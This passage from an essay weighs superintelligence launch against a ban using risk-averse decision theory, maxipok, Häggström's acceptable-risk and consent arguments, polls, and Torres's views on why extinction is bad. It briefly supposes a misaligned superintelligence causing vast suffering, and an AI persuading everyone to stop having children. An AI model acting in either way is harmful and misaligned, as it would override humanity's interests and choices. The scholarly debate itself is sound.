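Suppose a donation to prevent extinction raises the chance of the long happy future by three in 10 billion. It also raises the chance of the miserable future by one in 10 billion, because a small oligarchy might enslave everyone else if humanity lasts longer. The donation has an expected gain of 3 billion units and an expected loss of 1 billion, so by expected value it is worth making.

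Pettigrew assumes that the long happy future initially has a one-in-a-million chance. If R(x) = x², the 3-billion-unit gain shrinks to about 6,000 units, while the loss grows to about 2 billion. The donation then does harm, and a risk-averse utilitarian should prefer to support a hypothetical charity that works toward a peaceful end for humanity.

Pettigrew thinks this may apply even to people who don't mind risk. He imagines eight climbers roped together. Five would risk a dangerous stretch to reach the summit and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long run future*, Buchak similarly holds that morality requires a high degree of risk avoidance by default, especially in decisions that mainly affect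 future people.

Many readers will take the conclusion about extinction as proof that one of the premises is wrong. A later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, leaves open what to conclude. The probabilities are guesses, as Pettigrew admits, and the result depends heavily on how likely and how bad the miserable future is.

Buchak's theory can also favor preventing extinction. Pettigrew reports that Buchak used it to compare ways of spending a fixed sum of money, and concluded that people should put reducing the risk of extinction first, improving health today second, and improving the chances of a wonderful distant future third.

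The theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so its implications depend on what those outcomes are. If extinction is the worst that could happen, the theory counts against a dangerous launch. If something worse is possible, such as a future of vast suffering, a cautious person has to ask which policy makes that more likely. A misaligned superintelligence might bring it about, but so might a world government that enforced a permanent ban by terror.

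### Worst cases and acceptable risks

Maximin, the most extreme form of caution, is the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. It doesn't favor a ban on superintelligence, because extinction is the worst case under every policy. A launch could kill everyone, but so could a pandemic or a nuclear war during a ban. Bostrom's 2002 paper adds that an event in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might have set off a change in empty space that could destroy us at any moment. Maximin ignores probabilities, so a policy that made extinction less likely would rank no higher.

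Maxipok, Bostrom's own rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential disaster, takes probability into account. Its recommendation is the same whether the future would contain 10^16 lives or 10^45, so it doesn't depend on astronomical numbers. In the example with a 20% transition risk, the rule favors the 46-year wait.

As noted earlier, the rule fails for permanent bans, and it gives weight only to avoiding disaster. Someone who followed it strictly would accept the 2.9 billion deaths during the wait if waiting improved the chance of success by even one in a trillion. Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb, partly to steer people away from what he calls "feel-good projects."

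Another approach is to set a limit on acceptable risk. Häggström's 2025 paper opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But nobody would object to a maneuver with a risk of 10^−30, and Häggström suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. The limit must be somewhere between 10^−30 and 1%.

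Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't give a figure, but says his limit is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. He also warns against applying the limit separately to each new AI model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases.

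Setting a limit like this still involves weighing risks against benefits. Aaronson chose 2% partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Someone who thought those dangers were greater should accept a higher risk from AI.

### Consent

The taxi driver asks the passengers first, and Häggström thinks AI companies should also get permission before they risk everyone's lives. Doctors need consent from each patient, but he doesn't hold AI companies to that standard, because giving each person a veto would bring technological progress to a halt. He asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his 2026 essay on Bostrom's paper, he set the minimum at "a solid majority of the world's population."

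Under this requirement, a good expected value isn't enough to justify a launch, though the values and probabilities in the calculation stay the same. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching at a 5% risk of extinction would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,330. On Häggström's view, launching would still be wrong if most people refused the gamble.

A defender of the launch could reply that people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he does object to taking a 95% risk of killing everyone for a chance to give people very long lives.

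A ban also affects people who haven't agreed to it. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year ban, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. If launching and a ban both need majority support, there may be no permissible choice, even though superintelligence will either exist or not. This would happen if 40% of people wanted to launch, 40% wanted a ban and the rest were undecided.

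There are good reasons to make waiting the default. Launching superintelligence would expose people to a new danger, while a ban would leave them with the dangers they already face. Sick people may accept risky surgery for themselves, but that doesn't entitle them to impose the risk on everyone else in the hospital. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas voters could lift a ban later.

These reasons work best for a short ban. A permanent one would bind people who haven't been born, and it might deprive billions of a cure without ever giving them a say. Enforcing any ban would require governments to inspect data centers and punish people who broke the rules, which itself needs public support. So the demand for consent applies to a ban too, and it becomes stronger the longer the ban is meant to last.

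The available polls suggest a launch today wouldn't have public consent. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 polling of American adults, 64% agreed with its call for a prohibition and 5% supported the status quo. In the 2026 survey mentioned earlier, more than half of the AI researchers who took part favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

Neither result shows what most of the world wants. Americans are about 4% of humanity, and AI researchers are a tiny and unusual group. The institute's statement also doesn't mention people who might die during the prohibition, so people who agree with it may not accept a ban that lasts for decades. Still, 5% is so low that different wording probably wouldn't produce a majority.

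### Why extinction would be bad

The figure assigned to extinction also depends on what would be bad about it. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates "Going Extinct," the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct," the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that a violent process would be terrible, because people would suffer and die early. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad, while on further-loss views it is also bad that humanity would have no future.

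Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children. Nobody is forced or killed, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Nothing bad has happened on an equivalence view, but on a further-loss view this is an enormous tragedy, and some people would consider the lost future far worse than even a violent extinction.

Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, grants that Torres's overview may be a useful introduction but criticizes Torres for describing whole schools of thought from a few texts and for relying on imagined scenarios. The objection to scenarios would matter if Torres were estimating the risk, but even an unlikely scenario can show what someone values.

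These views can lead to very different conclusions about delay. Suppose a ten-year wait would lose 620 million lives that an immediate launch would save, and every death counts equally. The table shows roughly how much the wait must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile.

| How bad it is to lose the future | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|
| Not bad in itself (equivalence view) | 7.8 percentage points |
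| As bad as another 8 billion deaths | 3.9 points |
| As bad as 800 billion deaths | 0.08 points |
| As bad as losing 10^16 lives | 0.000006 points |

If a 20% risk falls by 5% a year, ten years of waiting lowers it by about 8 percentage points. That is just enough to justify the wait on an equivalence view and far more than enough on the others.

The middle rows describe people who think the end of humanity would be a great loss but not an astronomical one. Torres lists several reasons for a further-loss view that don't depend on counting future lives. Extinction would end art, friendship and science, leave shared human projects unfinished, and perhaps remove the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons. Someone who accepts these reasons can care a great deal about humanity's survival without basing every decision on tiny probabilities.

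People who hold an equivalence view can also strongly oppose a dangerous launch. Torres holds a qualified version and still wants humanity to do a great deal to prevent such catastrophes. Extinction might involve more suffering than other disasters, because people who knew it was happening couldn't take comfort in the thought that life would go on elsewhere.

Some people who hold equivalence views don't add up benefits and harms. The contractualist philosophers Torres discusses ask whether an action breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People facing an involuntary early death could surely reasonably reject a principle that let others gamble with their lives, though people dying of old age might reject one that forbade any attempt to save them.

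Torres also discusses people who think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, such as the philosopher David Benatar, who believes being born is always a harm. Nearly all of them condemn killing people to bring about extinction. For them, the absence of future people makes extinction less bad, so a delay would have to lower the risk by more than 7.8 points.

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death doesn't harm the person who dies. Someone who accepts both this and an equivalence view has no reason to think that an instant, painless extinction that nobody sees coming would be bad. But they also lose most of the case for hurrying, because death from old age wouldn't harm anyone either, apart from the suffering before it.
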